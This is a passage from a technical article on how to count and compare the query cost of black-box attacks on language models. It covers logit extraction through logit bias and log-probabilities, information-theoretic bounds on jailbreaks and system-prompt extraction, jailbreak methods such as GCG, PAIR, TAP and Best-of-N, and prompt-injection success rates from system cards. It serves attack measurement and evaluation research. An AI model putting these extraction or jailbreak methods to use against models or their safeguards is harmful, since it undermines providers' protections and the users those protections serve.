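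Even that estimate assumes the same query always gets the same answer. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service sometimes returned slightly different scores for an identical query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. To handle this, they left a second token unbiased. The difference between the two unbiased tokens' scores identifies which copy answered, so the attacker can group the answers by copy. With four copies, the estimate rises to 133,000 calls.

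Without log-probabilities, they estimate 800,000 calls, or eight per token, using a method they credit to a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues. That is 40 times the 20,000 calls needed by the stable method with log-probabilities. The estimate looks too low for this method. Narrowing a range of 100 down to one millionth takes eight steps if each step cuts the range to a tenth, but 27 if each step is a yes-or-no answer, which can only halve it. A plain binary search would therefore need about 2.7 million calls, more than 100 times as many as the stable method. The best method of Carlini and colleagues would reduce this to 370,000, at somewhat lower precision. The estimated ratio for the same pair of interfaces can therefore be 15, 40 or over 100, depending on how efficiently the attacker searches and how exact the result has to be.

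An attacker who wants the logits for many prompts needs far fewer queries per prompt. A language model computes its 100,000 logits by multiplying a much shorter internal list of numbers by a fixed table of weights. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this list has 4,096 numbers in gpt-3.5-turbo. The logits for any prompt are therefore a weighted sum of the logits for 4,096 other prompts, provided none of those 4,096 sets of logits is itself a weighted sum of the others.

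For example, suppose a model has a three-token vocabulary and two internal numbers, and the attacker has already collected two full sets of logits, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). For a new prompt, the attacker measures only the first two logits and gets 4 and 5. The new set must be four times the first plus five times the second, so the attacker can calculate the third logit as 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23 without querying it.

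In the full-sized model, the attacker first collects 4,096 complete sets of logits. After that, the attacker measures only 4,096 logits for each new prompt and calculates the other 96,000 or so. At five logits per call, each new prompt takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000.

The preparation takes about 82 million calls, at 20,000 for each of the first 4,096 sets. The average per set is then about 8,700 calls if the attacker wants 10,000 sets in all, 1,600 for 100,000 sets and 880 for a million. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, one person can also do the preparation and share it with others, who then need only 800 calls per set. An exchange rate between this interface and one that returns full scores could be 20,000, 800 or anything in between, and a reader can't tell which applies without knowing how many prompts the attacker had in mind and who did the preparation.

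The next table combines these results, using the stable reference-token method and the best rates of Carlini and colleagues. The last column is less precise, especially in its first row.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Full scores | Top 5 log-probabilities and a logit bias | Chosen token only and a logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token's logit, relative to the top token | 1 query | 1 query | about 10 |
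| All 100,000 logits for one prompt | 1 query | 25,000 | 370,000 |
| The same, after preparation | 1 query | about 1,000 | about 15,000 |

The rate between the last two columns stays between 10 and 15, but the rate between the first two ranges from 1 to 25,000, even though the interfaces are the same in every row. A prepared attacker who sees no scores needs about 15,000 queries for a new prompt, which is fewer than an unprepared attacker needs when seeing five scores at a time. This could happen if somebody collected the 4,096 sets before a provider withdrew its log-probabilities. The advantage would last until the provider changed the model's final layer.

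### What the attacker is allowed to send

Every rate so far depends on the attacker being able to set a logit bias. Without one, repeating a query to an interface that returns five log-probabilities shows the same five tokens each time and never reveals the sixth. Two services can therefore return identical answers even though an attacker can learn much more from the one that accepts a logit bias.

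Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and by the time the paper appeared in 2024, OpenAI and Google had both changed their interfaces. OpenAI kept the logit bias and the log-probabilities but stopped the bias from affecting which log-probabilities the user sees. An attacker could still use the bias to make a token the model's top choice but could no longer read that token's log-probability, and had to use methods that take at least 3.7 queries per logit. This small change raised the number of queries needed per logit about fifteenfold, although the model's weights stayed the same. If the bias still affected which log-probabilities the user sees, OpenAI's present limit of 20 log-probabilities would give an attacker 19 logits per query.

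OpenAI made an earlier change with a similar effect in 2023, when it stopped letting users request log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt as well as for the reply. Until then, a single long prompt could return scores at every position.

Providers have since closed off more of these options, particularly on their strongest models. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities and, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, doesn't let users set the temperature either. The November 2026 entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lists no change to either option. OpenAI allows both options on the rest of the GPT-6 family, but only with reasoning turned off. Its newer programming interface, described in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, can also return log-probabilities on request.

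Anthropic's recent models also restrict the temperature. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, documents that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default. Claude 5 Sonnet instead ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who requests temperature zero from Claude 5 Sonnet will therefore get no error, and may mistake random answers for deterministic ones.

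| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Default only |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 tokens per position, with reasoning off | Adjustable, with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None through the layer for OpenAI-compatible software | Default only; other values cause an error |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | None through the same layer | Default only; other values have no effect |

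It is less clear which models still accept a logit bias. OpenAI still lists it for its older programming interface, but its GPT-6 guide doesn't mention it, so a tester would have to try it on each model. No one can repeat all of the 2024 measurements either, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists one of the models that Carlini and colleagues attacked, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, for shutdown on September 28, 2026.

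### When only text comes back

An attacker who receives only text can still estimate a token's probability by asking the same question many times. At ordinary temperatures, the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If 1 in every 100 replies begins with "Sydney", the probability of "Sydney" as the first token is about 1%.

The usual formula for the error of a proportion gives the number of samples. If p is the true probability and n the number of samples, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). To bring this down to a fraction r of p itself, the attacker needs

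n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 10% of its value (0.1 of a percentage point) takes n = 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 samples. About a third of such estimates would still be off by more than 10%. Reducing that to about one in 20 requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many samples, or 39,600. Since OpenAI's newer models return only one reply per request, each sample is a separate query.

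An interface that showed the log-probability would give the same number in one query, so the exchange rate here is 9,900. The rate depends heavily on the token's probability. For "Canberra", with its log-probability of −0.11 in the earlier example, 12 samples are enough, while a token with a probability of one in a million takes about 100 million. The attacker can use the same samples for every token, so 9,900 are also enough for any token more likely than 1%. If a token never appears in those 9,900 samples, the attacker can be fairly confident that its probability is below 0.03%, but can't tell whether it is 0.02% or practically zero.

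With a logit bias, the attacker would need far fewer samples to estimate the rare token's probability, even though the answer is still only text. The bias multiplies the token's odds by a known amount, so the attacker can raise the token until it appears about half the time, measure the raised odds, and divide by that amount to recover the original odds. Measuring odds near one half to within 10% takes about 400 samples, plus some more to find a suitable bias. The 400 stays the same whether the original probability was 1% or one in a million. Compared with sampling without the bias, that is fewer samples by a factor of about 25 in the first case and about 250,000 in the second.

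Temperature zero helps an attacker who can set a logit bias, because every answer is a clean comparison between tokens and a binary search needs no averaging. Without a logit bias, repeating the question is useless. The model returns its most probable token every time, apart from small variations in the hardware, so 9,900 identical replies contain no more information than one, and a token with a probability of 49% looks the same as a token with a probability of zero. The attacker could reword the prompt to get some variety, much as Ilyas and colleagues added noise to their images, but the share of rewordings that produce "Sydney" is a different quantity from the probability of "Sydney" after the original prompt.

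Reasoning models raise a similar problem at any temperature. Such a model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, and the chain is different each time. Repeated sampling measures how often the model reaches an answer across all its possible chains. A log-probability for that answer describes only the last step of one chain, and it can be close to zero, meaning near certainty, even if most other chains would have led to a different answer. The frequency is more useful to an attacker who wants to know how often a prompt will work. A single query with log-probabilities therefore can't replace the 9,900 samples, and neither measurement can replace the other, however many queries are made, unless the attacker also averages over many chains.

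## Can the worth of a query be measured in bits?

The exchange rates in the previous section ranged from 1 to 25,000 for the same two interfaces, depending on what the attacker wanted to learn. A unit that applied to every kind of answer would make separate rates for each task unnecessary. One candidate is the bit from information theory, which is the amount someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

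Let T be the thing the attacker wants to know and Z the answer that comes back. The mutual information between them is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T:

I(Z;T) = Σ p(z,t) log₂ [p(z,t) / (p(z) p(t))]

The sum covers every combination of an answer z and a truth t. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a filter is set to block a certain word, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. The filter is erratic, so a single test gives the right answer only 90% of the time. The two combinations with a right answer each have a probability of 0.45, and the two with a wrong answer each have a probability of 0.05. The sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or 0.53 bits.

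The binary entropy, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), gives the same number in fewer steps. It measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when one answer has probability p. The attacker starts with h(0.5) = 1 bit of uncertainty and has h(0.1) = 0.47 bits left after the test, so the test supplied 0.53 bits.

### What an answer can carry and what an attacker can use

The number of different answers an interface can return limits how many bits one answer can carry.

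| Answer | Most bits it could carry |
|---|---|
| Accepted or blocked | 1 |
| One of 1,000 labels | about 10 |
| 500 tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | about 8,300 |
| Scores for 1,000 classes, at 32 bits each | 32,000 |

Most answers carry far fewer bits than they could. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 inputs, the attacker can nearly always guess the answer in advance, so the average answer carries only 0.08 bits. Much of that information may also be useless to the attacker. In an untargeted attack on a photograph of a cat, it doesn't matter whether the new label is "fox" or "dog". The attacker only needs to know whether the label is still "cat", which is at most one bit, even if the label could carry 10.

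Capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many label queries one full-score query is worth. By capacity, one set of full scores is worth 3,200 labels (the last figure in the table divided by the figure for labels). In the 2018 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the ratio was 234, and better label-only attacks have probably reduced it since.

Mutual information with the right T avoids this problem, but its value depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who repeats a query to a deterministic model gains nothing the second time. An attacker with a good surrogate model can predict many of the target's answers, so each query yields fewer bits, even though the attack takes fewer queries overall.

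Counting bits works best when the attacker wants to pick out one item from a known list. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) shows that reliably identifying one of M possibilities takes roughly log₂ M yes-or-no answers, or about 20 for a million possibilities. The binary search of Cheng and colleagues is close to this minimum, since it used ten labels to find a distance to one part in 1,000.

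The same counting reproduces the minimum that Carlini and colleagues calculated for recovering a logit. With biases on 300 tokens, an answer that names one token carries at most about 8.2 bits. A logit that could lie anywhere in a range of 100 has 6,400 distinguishable values at 6 bits of precision, so finding it takes 12.6 bits. Dividing 12.6 by 8.2 gives about 1.5 queries per logit.

### Bits per query in attacks on language models

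Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a similar calculation for attacks on language models. Their Z is everything the interface shows the attacker, which may include the answer text, log-probabilities and the model's reasoning. T is a "target property", such as whether the model complies with a harmful request. They state that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

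N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most information about T that any one prompt can extract. With I = 0.1 bits and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 66 queries, and doubling I to 0.2 halves that to 33.

With such a formula, a provider could estimate how much protection it gives up by showing log-probabilities. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, suggests that providers use it to choose rate limits. *Spore* (2026), by other researchers, uses the formula to compare how many bits per query different attacks obtain when extracting private data.

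Kaneko and Baldwin tested it on seven models: gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The first task was jailbreaking, which succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. The second was extracting the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. The third, "relearning", was recovering an article that the researchers had made the model forget. The last two succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 for similarity to the original. Each attack could send the target up to 2,000 prompts, and each prompt counted as one query.

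Two of the attacks were adaptive, meaning they chose each prompt based on earlier replies. GCG changes the words at the end of a prompt and keeps changes that make agreement more likely than refusal. PAIR gives the target's refusal to a second model, which rewords the request. The non-adaptive attack kept paraphrasing the original request.

When the attacker saw only the answer text, success took about 1,000 queries. Adding log-probabilities reduced this to about 100, and showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. These figures are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin say that showing both log-probabilities and reasoning reduces the number of queries by about a factor of ten, and that the median jailbreak falls from thousands of queries to tens. "Thousands" is close to the cap of 2,000, so the experiment could not measure the slowest attacks properly.

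They then plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the estimated leakage I and fitted a line for each model. A slope of −1 means that doubling I halves the number of queries, as the formula predicts. The slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack. Lowering the temperature reduced the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries, and the points for the adaptive attacks stayed near a line with a slope of −1.

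The contrast between the two kinds of attack is less informative than it looks. The paraphrasing attack ignores log-probabilities, so it takes the same number of queries whether or not the interface returns them. If adding them raises the estimated I, that constant count pulls the slope toward zero.

### A secret that takes one query

The formula fails in a simple case it is supposed to cover. Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no, and the interface returns T. Then I is 1 bit, and one query is enough to determine T with no error. But the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for an error rate of ε = 0.01 and 19.9 for an error rate of one in a million. Since one query is enough, neither figure is a true minimum, and the theorem is false as stated.

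The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can still be about T if they can guess it with few errors. For a yes-or-no T and an error rate ε below one half, the remaining uncertainty is at most the binary entropy h(ε). At ε = 0.01, that is 0.08 bits. T started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the answers must have supplied at least 0.92 bits.

The proof replaces h(ε) with a looser upper limit, log₂(1/ε), and concludes that at most 6.6 bits of uncertainty remain. This is true but uninformative, since there was only 1 bit to begin with. The next line then wrongly uses 6.6 bits, an upper limit on what the attacker still doesn't know, as a lower limit on what the attacker must learn from the answers. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has the same theorem and proof.

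For a T that is equally likely to be yes or no, Fano's inequality actually gives

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

As ε shrinks, this minimum levels off at 1/I. Scarlett and Cevher give the inequality used to derive it and warn that the usual simplified form of Fano's inequality is meaningless when there are only two possibilities.

They also advise care when queries are adaptive, because earlier answers change what a later query can reveal. Suppose the attacker wants a 10-bit password and a 100-bit key that the interface releases only to someone who sends the password. One query reveals the password, and the next reveals the key. At the start, the best available query yields 10 bits, so dividing 110 bits by 10 would suggest a minimum of 11 queries, when two are enough. The corrected formula holds for every adaptive attacker only if I is the most that a query could reveal at any stage of the attack, which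 is harder to measure than the leakage from a first query.

### When smaller errors do take more queries

The number of queries does grow with log(1/ε) if T stays fixed, each answer is independently unreliable, and no single answer is conclusive. For example, the erratic filter's answers are right 90% of the time, so an attacker can repeat the test and take the majority answer. The table compares the number of tests this takes with the numbers the two formulas give when I = 0.53.

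| Acceptable error | Tests needed for a majority vote | Minimum from the original formula | Minimum from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 25.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 23 | 37.5 | 1.9 |

Each hundredfold reduction in error takes another eight to ten tests, which is the logarithmic growth that Kaneko and Baldwin describe. Their formula still overstates the minimum in every row. The corrected formula gives a valid minimum, but a weak one because it does not account for this growth.

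Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker can achieve their minimum by tallying the evidence after each test and stopping once it is strong enough. They assume that every possible answer could occur whether T is yes or no, which rules out a test that simply returns T. They also use the wrong divisor. For small ε, such an attacker needs about log₂(1/ε)/D tests on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the answers are distributed when T is yes and when it is no. For the erratic filter, D is 2.54 bits and I is 0.53 bits, a factor of almost five, although Kaneko and Baldwin say that the two differ by a factor of at most two.

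If T has many possible values, the original formula can be valid but far too low. With K equally likely values, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of ((1−ε) log₂ K − 1)/I, which Kaneko and Baldwin also derive. A hidden prompt of 20 tokens, if every sequence were equally likely, would contain 332 bits. At ε = 0.01 the attacker needs at least 328/I queries, compared with 6.6/I from the simpler formula. At one in a million, the figure barely changes, to 331/I. The cost depends almost entirely on the length of the secret. (Real prompts are much more predictable than this, so they contain fewer bits.)

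### Knowing that an attempt failed

Even if the theorem were correct, the experiment would have a separate problem. The theorem treats T as a fixed secret that the attacker gradually uncovers, but in the experiment T is a label for whether an attempt succeeded. MBZUAI's example of T is "will this prompt succeed?" Kaneko and Baldwin used this success label to estimate I for all three tasks, including the two in which the attacker was trying to recover a long text.

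Knowing for certain that an attempt failed may be of little help to an attacker. Imagine two locks, each with a million possible combinations. The first only opens or stays shut, while the second also shows whether the number entered was too high or too low. One try on either lock fully reveals whether that try succeeded, so the information about success is the same. Yet the first lock takes about 500,000 tries on average and the second about 20, because they differ in how much a failed try reveals about the right combination. On the first lock, the first failed try reveals about 0.0000014 bits.

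This also makes the estimates for jailbreaks hard to interpret. The moderation classifier judges the text of the reply, so anyone who has the text can work out whether the attempt succeeded, and log-probabilities can't add information about T. If the estimated I rises when the attacker gets them, there must be another reason, perhaps that successes became more common in the sample or that the richer input was easier for the estimating network to use. Log-probabilities may well contain information that helps an attacker choose the next prompt, but that information is about a different T.

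I is difficult to estimate. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a network to tell real pairs of replies and labels from mismatched ones, using three methods that each give a lower bound on I, and kept the highest result. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), two of the methods, MINE and NWJ, have high variance, while the third, InfoNCE, has low variance but depends on the batch size, the number of examples the network processes together. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) shows that InfoNCE can't exceed a ceiling set by the batch size. Kaneko and Baldwin used a batch size of 32, which puts the ceiling at 5 or 6 bits depending on the version of InfoNCE, so the ceiling doesn't matter for a yes-or-no T.

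*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can use N samples to guarantee a lower bound on mutual information much above ln N. This limit would matter for a hidden prompt worth hundreds of bits, because guaranteeing a leak of even 100 bits would take an impossible number of samples.

Kaneko and Baldwin call their estimates of I conservative because the true value may be higher, but underestimating I is dangerous for a provider. I is in the denominator, so if the true leakage is 0.1 bits and the estimate is 0.05, the calculated minimum is twice as high as it should be, and a provider that based a rate limit on it would overestimate the attacker's work. Taking the highest of three noisy estimates can also overestimate I, so the error could go either way. Their observation that no adaptive attack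 fell below the plotted minimum therefore doesn't confirm that the minimum is real.

In these tests, GCG and PAIR needed about half as many queries when the estimated leakage doubled. Someone who measured leakage the same way on a similar model might use this pattern to predict how those two attacks would perform.

The tenfold difference is not a general exchange rate between text and log-probabilities, partly because GCG works differently in the two settings. Without access to the log-probabilities, GCG estimates them by sampling replies, much as the 2018 label-only attack estimated scores from 50 noisy copies of an image. Some of the difference may come from the extra queries this sampling requires, which a better text-only attack could avoid.

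### Bits about where the errors are

For a classifier, a more suitable T is the location of the inputs it gets wrong. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, took this approach for classifiers with two labels. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but doesn't know which examples the classifier was trained on, so it can't tell exactly where the classifier's errors are. After q label queries, the attacker must choose a rule for altering inputs. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

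Let b be the chance that the best possible rule would succeed if the attacker had to choose it without any queries. A sequence of q yes-or-no answers can come back in at most 2^q different patterns, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. The chance of success is therefore at most 2^q × b. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / b)

If the best blind choice works one time in a million, a 99% chance of success takes at least 20 queries.

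This minimum can differ between two classifiers with the same interface. Głuch and Urbanke considered a task in which the two classes lie on parallel lines. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has small irregularities all along its decision boundary. The number of queries needed to attack it grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If a classifier's boundary is instead a single straight line between the classes, the attacker can locate that line with two binary searches, regardless of the number of training examples.

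The argument gives a much weaker lower bound when each answer carries more information. With 1,000 possible labels, q queries can produce 1,000^q patterns of answers, and the minimum drops from 20 queries to 2. With 32,000 bits of scores per answer, the minimum is one query, whereas the Square Attack averaged 134 queries per success on an undefended ImageNet network. Calculating b for a commercial classifier would also be very difficult, because it depends on how the errors would have moved if the developer had trained the same model on a different sample of data.

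## What counts as one query to a model that writes text?

An image classifier gives one answer to each picture, so the number of queries an attacker has made is rarely in doubt. A language model can return several replies to one request or hold a long conversation. It can also work as an agent, completing a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Researchers have used several units to count queries to language models.

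Suppose an attacker writes a program to get one forbidden answer out of a model. The program holds two conversations. In each, it sends a 200-token message, asks for five 300-token replies, and keeps the most promising one. It then sends another 200-token message and asks for five more replies.

| Unit | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1 | One run of the program from start to finish |
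| Conversation | 2 | A series of messages that build on each other |
| Conversation turn | 4 | One message and the reply to it |
| API request | 4 | One call to the provider's programming interface |
| Generated response | 20 | Each of the five replies to each request |
| Token | 7,800 | 1,800 sent and 6,000 returned |

The program sends 1,800 tokens rather than 800 because the second request in each conversation repeats the first message and the reply. This assumes that the service counts a prompt once, however many replies it returns. Turns and requests match in number here, but an agent can make dozens of requests while working on a single user message.

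Requests and responses are the easiest units to confuse. A program that collects 20 responses through 4 requests would need 20 requests on OpenAI's newer models, which return only one response per request, although the attacker would receive the same amount of text.

### One response, one call

*Fair ASR* counts target calls. A target call is one response that the attacked model generates independently, even if several responses arrive together. The program above therefore makes 20 target calls. However, *Fair ASR* tested only attacks in which each prompt stands alone, and it does not yet cover conversations.

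Refusals, failed generations and replies that a provider blocks also count. In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the service's filter blocked 40.4% of 1,580 target calls, so leaving out the blocked ones would have cut the total to about 940. Some attacks also use the target for a warm-up before they start on a particular request, and *Fair ASR* counts those responses as well. This rule is strict for an attacker with hundreds of requests, who might be able to reuse one warm-up for all of them.

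The argument for counting calls to the target is that every black-box attack must make them, while only some attacks use other models. Calls are also easier to count than a closed model's computation, and repeated attacks can get an account suspended.

The researchers allowed each of 11 attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per harmful request, stopping at the first success. They attacked five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which another model judged at least one response successful.

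The ranking changed with the budget. On the smallest Llama model, with 200 requests from a collection called HarmBench, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. (Unlike Best-of-N, TAP uses a second language model to write its prompts.) The later gap is only nine requests, and *Fair ASR* warns against reading much into small differences. But the same reversal appears in the averages for all five models on a second collection, JailbreakBench:

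| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The target matters as well. On GPT-4o, with the HarmBench requests and all 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 85.0% and Best-of-N on only 54.5%.

*Fair ASR* also reports the average number of target calls per request, which on HarmBench was 3.9 for ReNeLLM and 42.5 for Best-of-N. A request that never succeeds counts as 100 calls in this average. Best-of-N failed on 18.7% of requests, so failures account for 18.7 of its 42.5 calls, and its successes took about 29 calls each. With a budget of 1,000 calls instead of 100, its average would very likely have been higher, even if the first 100 calls had produced the same results. An average that leaves out failures has the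 opposite problem, as with the defended CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Calls to other models

ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it uses many responses from the model that writes its prompts. *Fair ASR* counts these responses separately as attacker calls. To reach 60% success on the smallest Llama model with the JailbreakBench requests, ReNeLLM needed only one target call per request but made an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls, since an ordinary program can produce its random variations of a prompt.

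Which of these attacks is easiest to carry out depends on the attacker. Someone who runs the prompt-writing model on their own computer and fears losing their account with the provider would probably choose ReNeLLM. Someone who has plenty of access to the target model but no second model to write prompts would do better with Best-of-N.

Attacker calls are also hard to compare with each other, because a better attacker model can succeed more often with the same number of target calls. Replacing one seven-billion-parameter attacker model with another of about the same size raised the average HarmBench success rate of an attack called AutoDAN from 27.7% to 49.0%, with the same budget of 100 target calls.

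Studies also call judge models, which grade the replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used five judge models to check every apparent success and required at least four to agree. Such checks are needed only for the research, because a real attacker can read the reply. But when a judge steers the search, its calls are part of the attack. ReNeLLM has a filter model check each draft prompt, and *Fair ASR* leaves those checks out of both its target calls and its attacker calls, so even the sum of the two undercounts ReNeLLM's model calls.

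Some attacks use the target model for several tasks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack called rewriting, in which the target also rewords the request and checks whether its own reply was a refusal. They list up to 25 target responses per request, one for each round of rewording. If every round also takes one call to reword and one to check, the target generates up to 75 responses. *Fair ASR*'s definition would count all 75, which seems right because the provider has to generate all of them and can log them.

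### How 1% becomes 98%

If each response has a chance p of succeeding, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this gives 9.6% for 10 tries, 39.5% for 50 and 98% for 392, although the attack is equally effective per try in every case.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticized. An earlier study introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which collected eight responses under each of 49 model settings and picked the most promising of the 392. The study reported 89% success for this attack and 31% for GCG, but it allowed GCG only one response per request. Counting only responses is also somewhat unfair to Generation Exploitation, because GCG went through 500 steps of optimization before it produced its one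 response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the prompts that GCG produced during optimization.

They also tried the simplest attack, sending the plain request and sampling 50 responses. At a temperature of 2.0, which makes the model's word choices unusually random, this succeeded on 83% of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B. A survey of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a method that gets 50 tries should at least do better than sampling 50 responses to the plain request.

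More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. A check that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A judge model with stricter criteria found one for 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand found one for about 42%. With one response per request, both automated checks found no successes. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. If a judge wrongly counts 1 in 100 harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, then after 100 replies per request it will report at least one success for about 63% of requests, even if every reply is harmless.

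### What system cards call an attempt

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Many of the tests for agents concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 report how many such attempts succeed.

In the coding tests, an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The cards report success both by attempt and by scenario. For Fable 5.1 with no extra safeguards, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%) had at least one success. Both figures describe the same 8,000 attempts, so a reader who compares one model's attempt rate with another's scenario rate could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

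Such an attempt is a much larger unit than a target call. If an agent called its model 30 times in each run, 200 attempts would be 6,000 target calls. The same Fable 5.1 card also uses "attempt" for an even larger unit, one run of a simulated social media influence campaign that lasts several weeks.

Counting attempts also leaves out the work of preparing them. Gray Swan, the security company that built the automated attacker, trained it on the same 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models as targets. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, with the same limit of 200 attempts per scenario.

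Gray Swan's separate benchmark uses attacks that people devised in public competitions and measures the chance of success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Those attempts don't include the competitors' own failed tries. Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September card for Fable 5.1. Between the two cards, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test also allowed safety classifiers to pass some requests to an older model.

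That last practice makes it harder to say which model an attempt was aimed at. In the coding test where Fable 5.1 had a 9.26% attack success rate, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369, and none of the attacks in those requests succeeded. The 9.26% rate therefore describes how often attacks succeed against a customer's agent, but it almost entirely reflects how Opus 4.8 responded.

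With prompt injection, the attacker might never query the target. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that summarizes it. The attacker writes one message, and other people's agents make all the calls to the model.

### Why tries are rarely independent

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If 10 out of 100 requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other 90 never succeed, the average success rate is 1% per try. From that average, the formula gives a 98% chance of success after 392 tries per request, but the attacker would actually succeed on only 10% of the requests.

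Tests of agents show this pattern. The table compares some published results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the success rate for a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and the rest are from Anthropic's two cards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted success | Actual success |
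|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% (10 of 110 scenarios) |

The actual rate is lower every time. For Opus 5, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. An attacker would succeed about once in 13 attempts in that scenario, but might make thousands of attempts in one of the other 13 scenarios without succeeding.

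Running the formula backward is just as risky. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives an equation for estimating the success rate of one attempt from the rate for K attempts, and warns that the equation assumes independent and identical attempts. For Opus 4.5, a 63% success rate in 100 attempts would give an estimate of about 1% per attempt, but the measured rate was 4.7%.

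Adaptive attacks can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because each try uses the last reply. In the JailbreakBench results above, PAIR succeeded on 0.8% of requests with one call. Five independent tries at that rate would succeed on at most 3.9%, but PAIR reached 29.8%, so its later calls must have been much more likely to succeed than its first.

How an attack divides up its tries can also matter. On the model Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first gave the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and it succeeded on 64% of requests. The DeepInception attack, with a single response, succeeded on 32%. They then allowed each attack up to five responses, which left rewriting with one search. Rewriting succeeded on 16% of requests and DeepInception on 66%. Rewriting now had both fewer responses and fewer fresh starts, so the experiment doesn't show which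 reduction hurt it more.

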